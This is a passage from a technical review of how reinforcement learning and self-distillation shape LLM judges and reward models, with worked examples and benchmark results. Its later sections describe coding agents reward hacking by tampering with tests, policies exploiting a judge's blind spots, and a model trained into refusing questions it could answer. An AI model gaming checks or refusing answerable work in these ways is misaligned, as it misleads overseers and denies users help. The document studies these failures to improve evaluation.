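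The same could be true of the nurse rule, since a base model can presumably represent a nurse's name without associating it with a better letter. So a flat probe result shows that training hasn't made a fault easier to detect in the activations, but not whether the fault now affects the verdict more.

Training in the lazy regime can also build such links. The extrapolation is linear in the model's parameters, but the gradients are complicated functions of the text, so even small parameter changes can combine existing skills in new ways.

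There is direct evidence that judges encode more about response quality than their verdicts show. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on pairs in which the better-looking response is the worse one. Even after averaging over both orders of the responses, the judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of that came from surface features, since picking the shorter response would have scored 79.9%. With the influence of length, position and other surface features removed, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

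The gap nearly vanished on benchmarks where length doesn't predict the label, and probes had no advantage when judges scored single responses against a rubric. The probe was also trained on human labels, so its results show that the information was available, not that the judge was treating it as a standard. Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that they show the information is readable and that altering activations can change the verdict, but not that the judge used this information to reach its verdict. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge (2026)* similarly found strong evaluative signals inside small models that write poor judgments.

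In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model on identical maths data, one with RL and one with supervised training. They compared the models with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of several models using one shared list of features. RL mostly kept the base model's features and changed their strength, while supervised training added many new ones.

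Shi and colleagues next looked at questions that only the RL-trained version of each of two models got right. In each model, they identified at most a few dozen features that were more active on these questions after RL. Amplifying those features in the base models corrected between 12% and 56% of the questions, which suggests that the base models already had the necessary knowledge. But the questions were multiple choice, mostly with four or five options, so random answers would have corrected 20% to 25% of them, and only the larger gains are persuasive.

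*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When (2025)* reports stronger results on maths. Adding fixed directions to base models' activations recovered about 76% of the performance of four RL-trained models, but far less for models distilled from a teacher. This suggests that RL mainly taught the models when to use reasoning mechanisms they already had.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs (2026)* reaches the opposite conclusion. In a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, it identifies 13 features whose association with reasoning was near zero early in RL and rose steadily, and it argues that RL created them. Several respond to stock phrases, such as "we can write" or the words that introduce a final answer. Such a feature will seem absent if the model rarely writes the phrase, so RL may only have made the model write it more often. *Localizing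 RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature (2026)* also finds features specific to an RL-trained model that uses tools, but they do not account for all of its new ability.

A more direct test would be to find the feature that represents whether a response violates a criterion, such as a word limit, and suppress it in the judge both before and after RL. If suppressing it changed only the trained judge's verdicts, training would have connected an existing feature to the verdict. The judge would then be applying a standard it had not used before, even if every probe result was the same before and after training.

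## Supplying a missing criterion through explanations, teachers and tools

The simplest way to give a judge a missing criterion is to write it in the prompt. The hospital could add one sentence about contact nurses, and any instruction-tuned model would probably follow it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* measured how much written criteria help a judge that scores responses without reasoning first. A stronger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a rubric for each request. Adding these rubrics to the prompt of a 14-billion-parameter model with no judge training raised its agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Once the model had trained on the reference judge's scores, rubrics made little difference (87.8 without them, 89.7 with them), so it had apparently learned from the scores most of what the rubrics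 could add.

A rubric helps only if its writer knows which criteria will matter. Annotators often discover these criteria while comparing two responses, and their explanations can supply ones that nobody thought to put in a prompt.

### Learning from annotators' reasons

Hong and colleagues train judges on such explanations through self-distillation, in which one model serves as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains the request and the two responses, and the student writes a judgment as usual. The teacher's prompt also contains the annotator's reason. At each position in the student's judgment, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. The student's prompt never includes the reason, so the trained judge doesn't need one.

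In the landlord example, the reason might be "A stays within the 40-word limit". Suppose the student is about to name its first criterion, and gives "completeness" a probability of 0.85, "clarity" 0.149 and "length" 0.001. The teacher, with the reason in its prompt, gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The loss at this position is the reverse KL divergence,

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ *p*(*a*) · log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)),

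where the sum runs over every possible next token *a*, *p* is the student's probability and *q* is the teacher's. Here it comes to 1.87. It is zero wherever the two agree, and the loss for a whole rollout is the average over its positions.

GRPO could reinforce "length" only after a rollout had used the word, which would happen about once in 1,000 attempts. Self-distillation raises its probability every time a rollout reaches this point, whichever word the student goes on to write. But the reverse KL still favours tokens the student already uses. One step of training raises a token's score in proportion to

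*p*(*a*) · (KL − log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*))),

so the first update raises "clarity" about 26 times as much as "length", although the teacher prefers "length". A forward KL, which swaps the student and the teacher, would raise "length" at once and lower "clarity". A very rare criterion can therefore be slow to learn even when the teacher points straight at it.

Hong and colleagues measured how the loss was distributed across the tokens of 102 rollouts from a 30-billion-parameter model. The passages in which the judge names and defines its criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the loss. The names alone, such as "correctness", made up 0.4% of the tokens and 11.1% of the loss, so their loss per token was roughly 30 times that of the rest of the text.

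They then trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 and compared self-distillation with Dr. GRPO, which rewarded only the verdict. (The masked version leaves part of each rollout out of the loss.)

| Accuracy (%) | 4B, outcome RL | 4B, self-distilled | 4B, masked | 30B, outcome RL | 30B, self-distilled | 30B, masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 68.9 | 75.7 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
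| Factuality | 62.7 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Focus | 75.8 | 80.2 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| Maths, RM-Bench | 94.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Maths, RewardBench 2 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 84.2 | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety, RewardBench 2 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 76.1 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

On the first three categories, which Hong and colleagues class as subjective, self-distillation beat outcome RL by 2 to 9 points. On maths it matched or trailed outcome RL, though the masked 30-billion-parameter judge trailed by only about six problems on RewardBench 2. Without masking, the larger model gained on subjective categories but lost ground elsewhere, and its average was no better than outcome RL's.

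Hong and colleagues treat factuality as a subjective category because the judge has to put accuracy ahead of persuasive writing. A judge that fails to do so gives too little weight to a criterion it already has. The gains of 6 to 8 points on factuality suggest that reasons help with this problem.

After removing ties and duplicates, they found that about 918 of HelpSteer3's 1,553 validation examples were exact copies of training examples. They removed these copies, but other judges' gains on HelpSteer3 may partly reflect memorisation.

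### Masking and the number of criteria

The masking depends on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The reason makes the teacher more certain than the student at some positions and less certain at others. When one annotator wrote that a response about TypeScript code "correctly includes" something, the teacher put a probability of 0.97 on "Correctness", while the student's probability was spread over several criteria. In another example, which involved judging a project description, the student put most of its probability on "Completeness", but the user's limit of one or two sentences led the teacher to spread its probability over "Precision", "Focus" and "Adherence".

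Hong and colleagues suspect that the student learns to repeat a particular word from the first kind of position, and learns the idea behind several words from the second. So they ranked the positions in each rollout by how much the reason reduced entropy and dropped the top 70% from the loss. This raised the average by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger.

Dropping 70% of positions at random produced no such gain, so the benefit doesn't come just from training on fewer tokens. But their explanation fits the smaller model less well, because keeping the positions where the reason reduced that model's entropy most also beat using all positions, by 0.7 points.

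They next collected the criteria that the two self-distilled 30-billion-parameter judges used in 300 judgments from each of three datasets, and grouped those with similar meanings. The masked judge used 4 more groups than the unmasked one under the loosest grouping and 26 more under the strictest, though the strictest is also the most likely to count two wordings of one criterion separately. They did not count the criteria of the base model or the outcome-trained judge, so it is possible that unmasked self-distillation reduced the number of criteria and masking only prevented that loss. The count is therefore not evidence that the masked judge gained criteria its base model lacked.

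### Limits on what reasons can teach

Reasons should also work for the nurse rule. If an annotator writes "B doesn't name the contact nurse", the teacher can use that reason even if the rule is new to it. The rule holds for every discharge letter, so the student could learn to apply it without seeing the reason.

What the student learns would depend on how consistently the annotators mention the rule. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a student trained with a forward KL can at best match the average of the teacher's predictions over the extra information the teacher might have received. With the reverse KL, the best match is a geometric average, which penalises omissions more heavily. Suppose the teacher gives the nurse criterion a probability of 0.9 when the reason mentions it and 0.001 when it doesn't, and 60% of reasons mention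 it. The ordinary average is 0.54, but the geometric average, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1, is only 0.19.

The teacher must also be able to use the reason. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) found that in coding, the gains from self-distillation rose almost linearly with how much better the model already performed with the feedback in its prompt. By that logic, a reason such as "nobody could finish this route in a day" would help the sightseeing judge only if the model can check opening hours against travel times once the issue is raised. Developers can't easily test this by comparing a judge's performance with and without the reason, because an annotator's reason usually gives away the verdict. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) warns that a model can solve problems well with extra information and still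 be a poor teacher.

A teacher that only scores text may be particularly weak at finding mistakes. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, gave teachers the reference solutions to maths and logic problems. The teachers' probabilities shifted little more at sentences where a student's reasoning went wrong than at sound ones. They shifted clearly at the errors when the teachers received critiques that a stronger model had written using the same solutions. This may help explain why self-distilled judges gained so little on maths. An annotator who writes "the second step drops a minus sign" has found the error for the teacher, unlike one who writes "A is more accurate".

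Hong and colleagues did not train a control judge on reasons from the wrong examples. That control matters because in the maths experiments in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026), much of one model's improvement appeared without any reference solution, and even the answer to a different problem worked about as well. In most of those runs the teacher could reason at length and the student could not, a difference absent from Hong and colleagues' setup. Still, when Hong and colleagues swapped reasons in their analysis of the teacher, its top-ranked criterion was only modestly less similar to the annotator's (0.647 instead of 0.713) at the positions where the reason made it more certain. Some of what the teacher teaches may therefore not depend on the particular reason.

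More detailed feedback was no better. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a rubric for each pair, nearly eight times as long as the annotators' reasons, the smaller masked judge averaged 77.7%, compared with 79.0% using the annotators' reasons. Hong and colleagues think the rubrics included criteria that hadn't decided the preference. They trained only models that reason briefly, and *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that similar training can make models that reason at length worse at searching for solutions.

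### Rewarding sound reasons

Another approach keeps RL but, like the combined rationale and outcome reward, makes the reward depend on the judge's reasoning. In R-Align, by Lai and colleagues, a second judge identifies the points that decided a reference judgment, checks whether the first judge's reasons cover them, and passes or fails the reasons as a whole. A rollout earns 1 if its verdict is right and its reasons pass, and 0 otherwise.

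On HelpSteer3, judges trained with R-Align had a lower share of right verdicts with wrong reasons than judges trained with outcome-only RL. The share was 29.2% compared with 46.9% for the 14-billion-parameter judge, and 34.6% compared with 44.6% for the 8-billion-parameter judge. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training references too, so the judges may partly have learned its way of arguing.

The R-Align judges were also more useful for training other models. A model trained with the larger R-Align judge averaged 61.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for one trained with the outcome-only judge. With the smaller judges, the averages were 59.7% and 57.6%. The smaller outcome-only judge did slightly worse than the same model with no judge training (58.1%).

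R-Align's reward gives no credit for lucky guesses, unlike a reward for the verdict alone. But the judge still learns nothing from a group in which no rollout finds the decisive point. The second judge has the decisive criterion, but the first judge never receives it, so this method suits a criterion that the first judge already uses occasionally or weighs too lightly, and would do little to help it learn the nurse rule.

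*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward to train a judge of mathematical proofs, called a verifier, with the criteria in its prompt. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. Under the prompt's instructions, a proof also can't score 1 if it cites a result from a paper without proving it, which is a convention that a model might not guess.

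Experts scored a set of proofs by these rules, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and theirs. This left a loophole. If the experts gave a proof 0.5, the verifier could also give it 0.5 because of a gap that didn't exist, and still receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues closed it with a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the faults in an analysis are real and justify the score. It learned to do this from experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. The verifier's new reward is

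*R* = *R*(format) × *R*(score) × *R*(meta),

so an analysis that earns 0 from the meta-verifier earns nothing overall, even if its score is exactly right.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier both measured this quality and supplied the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. In the last two rounds of training, the two models labelled new proofs without human help. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier confirmed or rejected the faults it reported. This let the verifier learn to find reliably the faults it had previously found only in some attempts, but the standard of proof still came from the written rubric and the experts.

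Invented faults do more harm when a system combines many checks. The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which also learned from a meta-verification reward, checks each proof eight times, and the system accepts only proofs that pass all eight checks. If the checks are independent and each has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, together they catch it 94% of the time. If each also has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, the system rejects 34% of sound proofs. Repeating the check doesn't help if the verifier never applies the criterion needed to find the flaw.

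*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the idea to images. Its verifier learned better when it marked faults with boxes than when it explained them in words.

### Learning from another judge's reasoning

R-Align never shows the judge the reference reasons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested the effect of teaching judges to write such reasoning. Some judges first imitated gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning and scores, then went through GRPO. Others had only GRPO, with rewards for matching the scores. The 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 89.3 with imitation and 86.0 without it. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, the difference was less than one point.

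The judges differed much more when they were used to train other models. Models trained with the GRPO-only judges scored well with those judges but poorly with gpt-oss-120b, whereas models trained with the imitating judges also scored well with gpt-oss-120b. The study concludes that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential. However, the successful models got their high scores largely by misleading the judges, so imitation may have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses along with its standards.

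RL contributed little after imitation, mainly reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%. Any criteria these judges gained almost certainly came from the reference judge.

The benefit could also have come from more careful checking. Judges that imitated longer reasoning, averaging 982 tokens instead of 43, agreed more with the reference judge (89.3 against 79.9). When judges had rubrics but didn't write out their reasoning, the models they trained still exploited those judges, which suggests that knowing the criteria isn't enough. Testing a judge that reasons and has the rubrics, but never imitated the reference judge, would help separate the two explanations.

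In principle, imitation can help with all four ways of lacking a criterion, because the teacher's text can introduce a rule and show how much it matters and how to combine it with other checks. This fits the maths results, where a model distilled from a stronger one solved problems its base could not. But the teacher needs to have the criterion first, so someone would have to tell it about the nurse rule before it could pass that rule on.

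### Running code to check a criterion

Sometimes a judge knows the criterion but can't apply it accurately. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, which was trained to write short Python programs, run them and use the results. In one example, the user wants a letter in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter O. Both TIR-Judge and Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, identified these two requirements. Qwen3-8B counted by reading and found 23 Os in response A and 20 in response B, but decided that B had more and picked B. TIR-Judge ran a program that found 58 and 60, and also found that B wasn't entirely in capitals, so TIR-Judge picked A.

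Letting the model run code barely helped before RL. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on pairs from five tasks with checkable answers was 65.5% without code, 65.7% with code, and 75.7% with code after RL. On the task made up of explicit constraints like those in the letter example, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 60.8% with code alone and to 80.8% after RL. Some of this improvement would probably have come from RL without code. When Xu, Chen and colleagues repeated the training with code disabled, the judge was worse on reasoning and instruction following but slightly better on chat and safety.

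A correct verdict earned the full reward only if the code ran without errors, used at most three executions and followed the required format. Otherwise it earned a tenth as much. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, using code also ruled out the full reward, so the designers partly decided when code is appropriate.

The judge that scored 75.7% had no teacher and alternated between RL and imitating its own best rollouts. A version that began by imitating Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.0% overall, though it did better on explicit constraints, at 85.7%. These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that a reference judge's reasoning is essential, because the two studies tested different things. TIR-Judge improved most at checking requirements that users had already stated, and Xu, Chen and colleagues used it to select the best of several answers, not to supply the reward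 for training another model. Even the version without a teacher got some of its training labels from programs that checked the users' constraints.

Code could help the sightseeing judge, which might write a program that compares arrival times with opening hours. It could also check the nurse rule perfectly once someone had stated it. Code can't help a judge that never attempts a check, or one that gives the result too little weight.

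### Whether this counts as reinforcement learning

Self-distillation that minimises reverse KL on the student's own rollouts is mathematically equivalent to RL with a reward for each token, equal to the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. It is therefore relevant to the question even though it doesn't reward right verdicts, and the choice of algorithm matters less than what the training signal contains.

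People also supply part of the criterion in ordinary outcome RL, because their labels reflect it, but the judge has to discover more for itself. A label shows only which letter the hospital prefers. R-Align's reward also indicates whether the judge's reasons were right, and an annotator's explanation can state the nurse rule outright. When a judge learns the rule from that explanation, the annotator has supplied the criterion and training has made the judge use it unprompted. TIR-Judge is the best evidence here that RL itself can teach something substantial, since code alone hardly helped and a teacher wasn't necessary, but the RL mainly taught the judge how to apply criteria.

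None of these experiments used a criterion that the base model was known to lack. Accuracy, relevance and word limits are familiar to an instruction-tuned model, so the case for teaching an unknown criterion rests on how the methods work. Developers could test this directly with the hospital's letters. They could train one judge on labels alone, another on labels with the annotators' reasons, and a third on labels with the same reasons shuffled between pairs, then test all three on new letters without mentioning the rule. If only the judge trained with the correct reasons consistently preferred letters that named a nurse, the explanations would have taught it a criterion that the labels had not.

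## Whether trained judges catch kinds of failure absent from training

A deployed judge also evaluates responses that fail in ways no annotator labelled or explained. Its developers hope that training on known faults will help it catch these too.

Whether a judge can reasonably be expected to catch a failure absent from its training depends on how new that failure is. Suppose a judge has trained on pairs in which the losing response breaks a word limit, cites an invented source or gets a sum wrong. A 90-word answer to a request for 60 words is a new instance of a known failure. A shopping list that stays within budget only because one price comes from an invented catalogue is a new combination of known failures, since the judge has to check the source and then redo the sum. A discharge letter that names no contact nurse fails on a criterion that affected none of the training labels.

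Even if a judge catches a failure of this last kind, training may only have made it apply a criterion its base model already had. If no training pair involved an allergy but the judge starts to reject recipes that ignore a user's allergy, it may simply be reading requests more carefully.

### What a fair test needs

Developers could sort failures into ten kinds, train a judge on eight and test it on the other two, then repeat this with different kinds left out. The prompt, the rubrics and the annotators' reasons would also have to omit the excluded kinds. A random split of the data wouldn't work, because most kinds of failure in the test set would also appear in the training set.

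The base model should take the same test as the trained judge, with the same prompt and the same number of samples. If a base judge is right 60% of the time on every pair, a majority vote over nine independent samples is right 73% of the time, which beats a trained judge that scores 70% with one sample. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found something similar when they used RL to teach models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Even when an answer key supplied the reward, the trained models were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than their base models, which sampled 32 answers and abstained on the questions where those answers disagreed most.

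A judge that rejects everything catches every failure, so the test must also include sound responses. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures the judge rejects and the share of sound responses it accepts, so a judge that rejects everything scores only 50%.

It also helps to check the judge's reasons. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses answers that contain a planted error and counts a rationale as correct only if it identifies that error. A judge gets no credit for saying generally that the other answer is more accurate, or for criticizing something else. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) compares verified runs of research agents with altered runs that contain particular failures, to find out which types judges systematically miss. If a judge were trained on only some of those types, the same comparison would test whether it catches the others.

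### Why rare failures have little influence

If one kind of failure decides 1 in 1,000 training comparisons and the judge guesses on those, it gets half of them wrong, which lowers its reward by 0.05 percentage points (0.001 × 0.5). Improving its accuracy by one percentage point on all the other comparisons would raise its reward by about 20 times as much.

Learning to look for the failure could even lower the reward. If the extra check also turned a right verdict into a wrong one on 1 in 1,000 of the other pairs, accuracy would fall by about 0.1 points, twice the most the check could add. The developers probably wouldn't notice either change, because with 1,000 validation pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points.

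Developers who know about a rare failure can add more examples of it to the training pairs. If the failure determined the correct answer in 1 in 20 comparisons, a judge that guessed on those would lose 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. But developers can't add examples of a failure nobody has thought of, and a judge's training accuracy doesn't drop if it misses a kind of failure that is absent from the training pairs.

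### Labels from tests and real consequences

The labels can still reflect a fault nobody knows about if they record what happened after a response rather than someone's opinion of it. Suppose the hospital labels discharge letters by whether patients later reached the right member of staff when they had a problem. Letters that name a nurse would tend to get better labels, even if nobody at the hospital had thought to require a name.

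Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, show how much the source of the reward can matter. They trained a robot's policy, the model that chooses its movements, to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. When a learned judge called Robometer supplied the reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Opening the wrong drawer doesn't complete the task, so the simulator needed no separate rule against it.

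This protection covers only faults that change the recorded outcome. Even with the simulator's reward, the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, including successful attempts, rose by about 5 percentage points. A robot that opened both drawers still counted as completing the task.

Tests and answer keys can also be wrong. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, three solutions passed even the hidden tests by using shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four legitimate solutions failed a hidden test. In one of Yue and Vance's datasets, the answer key rejected more than a third of the right answers, and a model trained with it learned to refuse 70% of new questions.

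### Critics trained with RL

Few studies directly test RL-trained judges on kinds of failure held out of training. The best-known early experiment that comes close is in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), in which OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used PPO to train the critic to score well under the reward model.

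Most of the training data contained inserted bugs, but one test used natural ones, which ChatGPT had produced and contractors had caught earlier. On these, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. A more informative comparison is with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training. CriticGPT caught more of the natural bugs than that version did, and a larger share of its claims were correct. When CriticGPT relied on RL alone, without an additional search over possible critiques, it could be less thorough than the production version of ChatGPT, which had much more training.

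This is good evidence that practice on artificial bugs helps with natural ones. It is much weaker evidence of transfer to new kinds of failure, because the contractors could insert whatever bugs they liked and probably covered most of the kinds that ChatGPT produces. The natural bugs were also typically easier for people to spot.

Another experiment tested the critic further from its training, on ChatGPT answers that one annotator had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The critic therefore seems to have found real faults outside code, although contractors did not judge most of the problems it reported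 to be that serious. McAleese and colleagues do not report how a critic without the special training would have done on these answers, so the ability may have come from the base model.

PRIMO R1, a more recent critic trained with RL, judges whether robots have completed their tasks. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports that it scored 67% on a collection of failures outside its training data. That collection may differ from the training data in its robots and cameras as well as its failures, and the score alone doesn't show how much RL contributed.

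### Transfer between kinds of robot failure

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer between kinds of failure more clearly, but its judge learned by supervised training. The researchers took recordings of successful robot tasks in a simulator and paired half of them with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot that lifts the red one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to detect these mismatches.

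Grislain and colleagues then tested the model on 400 failures from another simulator. About 85% of these were control errors, such as dropping an object or failing to grasp it, which the model had not trained on. It detected 89% of the 400 failures, while a larger model that had trained on the same kinds of failure detected 70%. They suggest that detecting either kind of error requires checking whether the robot's movement matches the instruction.

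The test contained no successful attempts, however, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%. The researchers also tested their model on real recordings, half of them with the wrong instruction, and the accuracy, precision and recall they report there make it possible to work out its false alarms:

| Judge, on real recordings | Failures it rejected | Successes it rejected | Accuracy |
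| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 28% | 25% | 51% |
| After training in simulation | 92% | 68% | 62% |

Training improved accuracy here, but it mostly made the model more likely to answer "failure" in an unfamiliar setting. The 89% may partly reflect the same tendency.

*FailBench* gives a less favourable result. On its 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, which include both successes and failures, the released I-FailSense model had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is chance level. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five models fine-tuned to detect failures with their base models, and all five did worse. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, correctly rejected every attempt in the only source made up entirely of failures, but its balanced accuracy on the other sources was 0.51. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model given only a prompt, had the best score, 0.77.

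The sources in *FailBench* differ in their robots, cameras, tasks and kinds of failure, so its results don't show which of these caused the decline. Some failures may also be hard to see in the recordings. On assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts are touching, no judge scored above 0.60.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots and other physical systems, describes a similar pattern in RoboJev-27B. This judge was fine-tuned on 52,598 recordings and reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings from a familiar environment. On recordings from other laboratories and robots, its AUROC was 0.890, slightly below its base model's 0.900.

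Fine-tuning can therefore make a judge much better at catching the kinds of failure it was trained on without helping it catch others. RL might do less damage because it tends to change a model less than supervised training does, but this is a guess until someone makes the same comparison with RL-trained judges.

### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the task's designers intended. A model in training can find new ways to do this, so a judge that monitors it may need to recognise hacks unlike any in its own training. The two benchmarks discussed here tested only prompted judges with no special training, so their results are a baseline for RL.

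*EvilGenie* gave coding agents 154 hard problems, along with some of the tests and an opportunity to cheat on them. The judge read each problem and the final solution, and decided whether the solution was legitimate. Gabor and colleagues count 12 cases of reward hacking among 308 solutions by two agents, though their breakdown by agent adds up to 11. Only four of these cases were on problems with unambiguous tests. GPT-5 caught all four and raised one false alarm, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo caught none.

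Four cases are too few to establish that a judge is reliable. A judge that caught only half of such hacks would catch four in a row about 6% of the time. People mainly reviewed the solutions that a judge or another automatic check had flagged, and only spot-checked the rest. Any kind of hack that none of these methods could detect would probably have counted as legitimate work.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested a much wider range of hacks. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 synthetic records of coding agents at work. Of these, 268 contain hacks, which fall into 54 kinds. The judges did not see the list of kinds. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% when it judged one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

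That score averages the F1 for hacked records and the F1 for clean ones, so random answers would score about 50%. Judges seem to score low on single records largely because they flag too few as hacked. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

The judges did better when they compared records, which suggests that they often had a relevant criterion but did not apply it when judging one record alone. They were also more likely to excuse a hack when the user in the record had accepted the work. RL could plausibly correct both habits, because a judge would lose reward each time it missed a labelled hack.

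Judges may need more than extra vigilance to catch other hacks. The judges identified the kind of hack fairly well when an agent tampered with tests, scoring about 0.6 to 0.95, but they scored between 0 and 0.4 on kinds that depended on the agent's intent or the wider context. Researchers could use TRACE to test transfer by training a judge on test tampering and measuring its detection rate and false alarms on the kinds that depend on intent or context.

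### How failures move toward what a judge misses

The kinds of failure a judge misses matter more once another model trains against it. In *CriticHack*, Robometer looked like a good judge before training, with an AUROC of 0.850 for separating successes from failures. It could barely separate successes from wrong-drawer failures, with an AUROC of 0.539, but those were only about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

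The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty explains what happened next. Before training, 17% of attempts succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer and 69% failed in other ways. If the judge scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.1, and β is 0.5, the optimal policy succeeds in 36% of attempts and opens the wrong drawer in 27%. Both shares rise because the judge scores both outcomes far above the other failures, even though it ranks success highest. Someone tracking only the success rate would think training was going well.

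Luo and colleagues also tested this reasoning on a task in which a robot had to stack the right cube. Before training, they correctly predicted which of three cube arrangements would see more wrong-cube failures after training. Failures in that arrangement rose from 20% to 69%. In the drawer task, they removed the effect by altering the images so that every object the instruction didn't mention was back in its original place. The judge then gave no credit for moving the wrong drawer. This needed no new labels, but the researchers had to know what kind of mistake they were trying to prevent.

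Yue and Vance found that a judge that rejects one kind of correct answer can train a model to refuse questions it could answer. Their models earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions that weren't in the training set. It still knew most of them, because it got 94% of the refused capitals right when the researchers prevented it from replying "I don't know".

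The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem. The reward did not reveal it either, because a refusal receives 0.5 whether or not the model knows the answer. A majority vote of several judges caused about the same loss, because the judges had the same uncertainty.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers:

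| Rejected answers, out of twelve | Known capitals refused, Llama | Known capitals refused, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

These results limit the argument that rare failures have little influence. Rejecting four answers, on about 0.5% of the training questions, was enough to make Llama refuse most questions in the category. The conditions favoured learning because the model could recognise the category from the question and could already say "I don't know". A judge might learn to catch a rare failure as quickly if it could easily recognise the failure and already rejected some responses of that kind. Neither condition holds for the nurse rule at the start of training.

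The same process could affect judges that learn from another judge's scores, as JudgeLRM did from GPT-4's. If the teacher consistently did not penalize one kind of fault in a few dozen pairs, the new judge might learn not to penalize it anywhere. But Yue and Vance studied short factual answers and could not settle whether blind spots spread the same way in more open-ended tasks.

Failures can become harder to detect even when the judge has no part in the training. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved a simulated robot's ability to place a cube in a tray by training it only on successes that the simulator had confirmed. A separate judge assessed the attempts through a fixed camera. Success rose from 66.8% to 97.0%, and the share of all attempts in which the judge wrongly accepted a cube still hanging from the gripper fell from 5.0% to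 0.9%. But among the attempts that left the cube hanging, the judge accepted 50.0%, compared with 31.1% without training.

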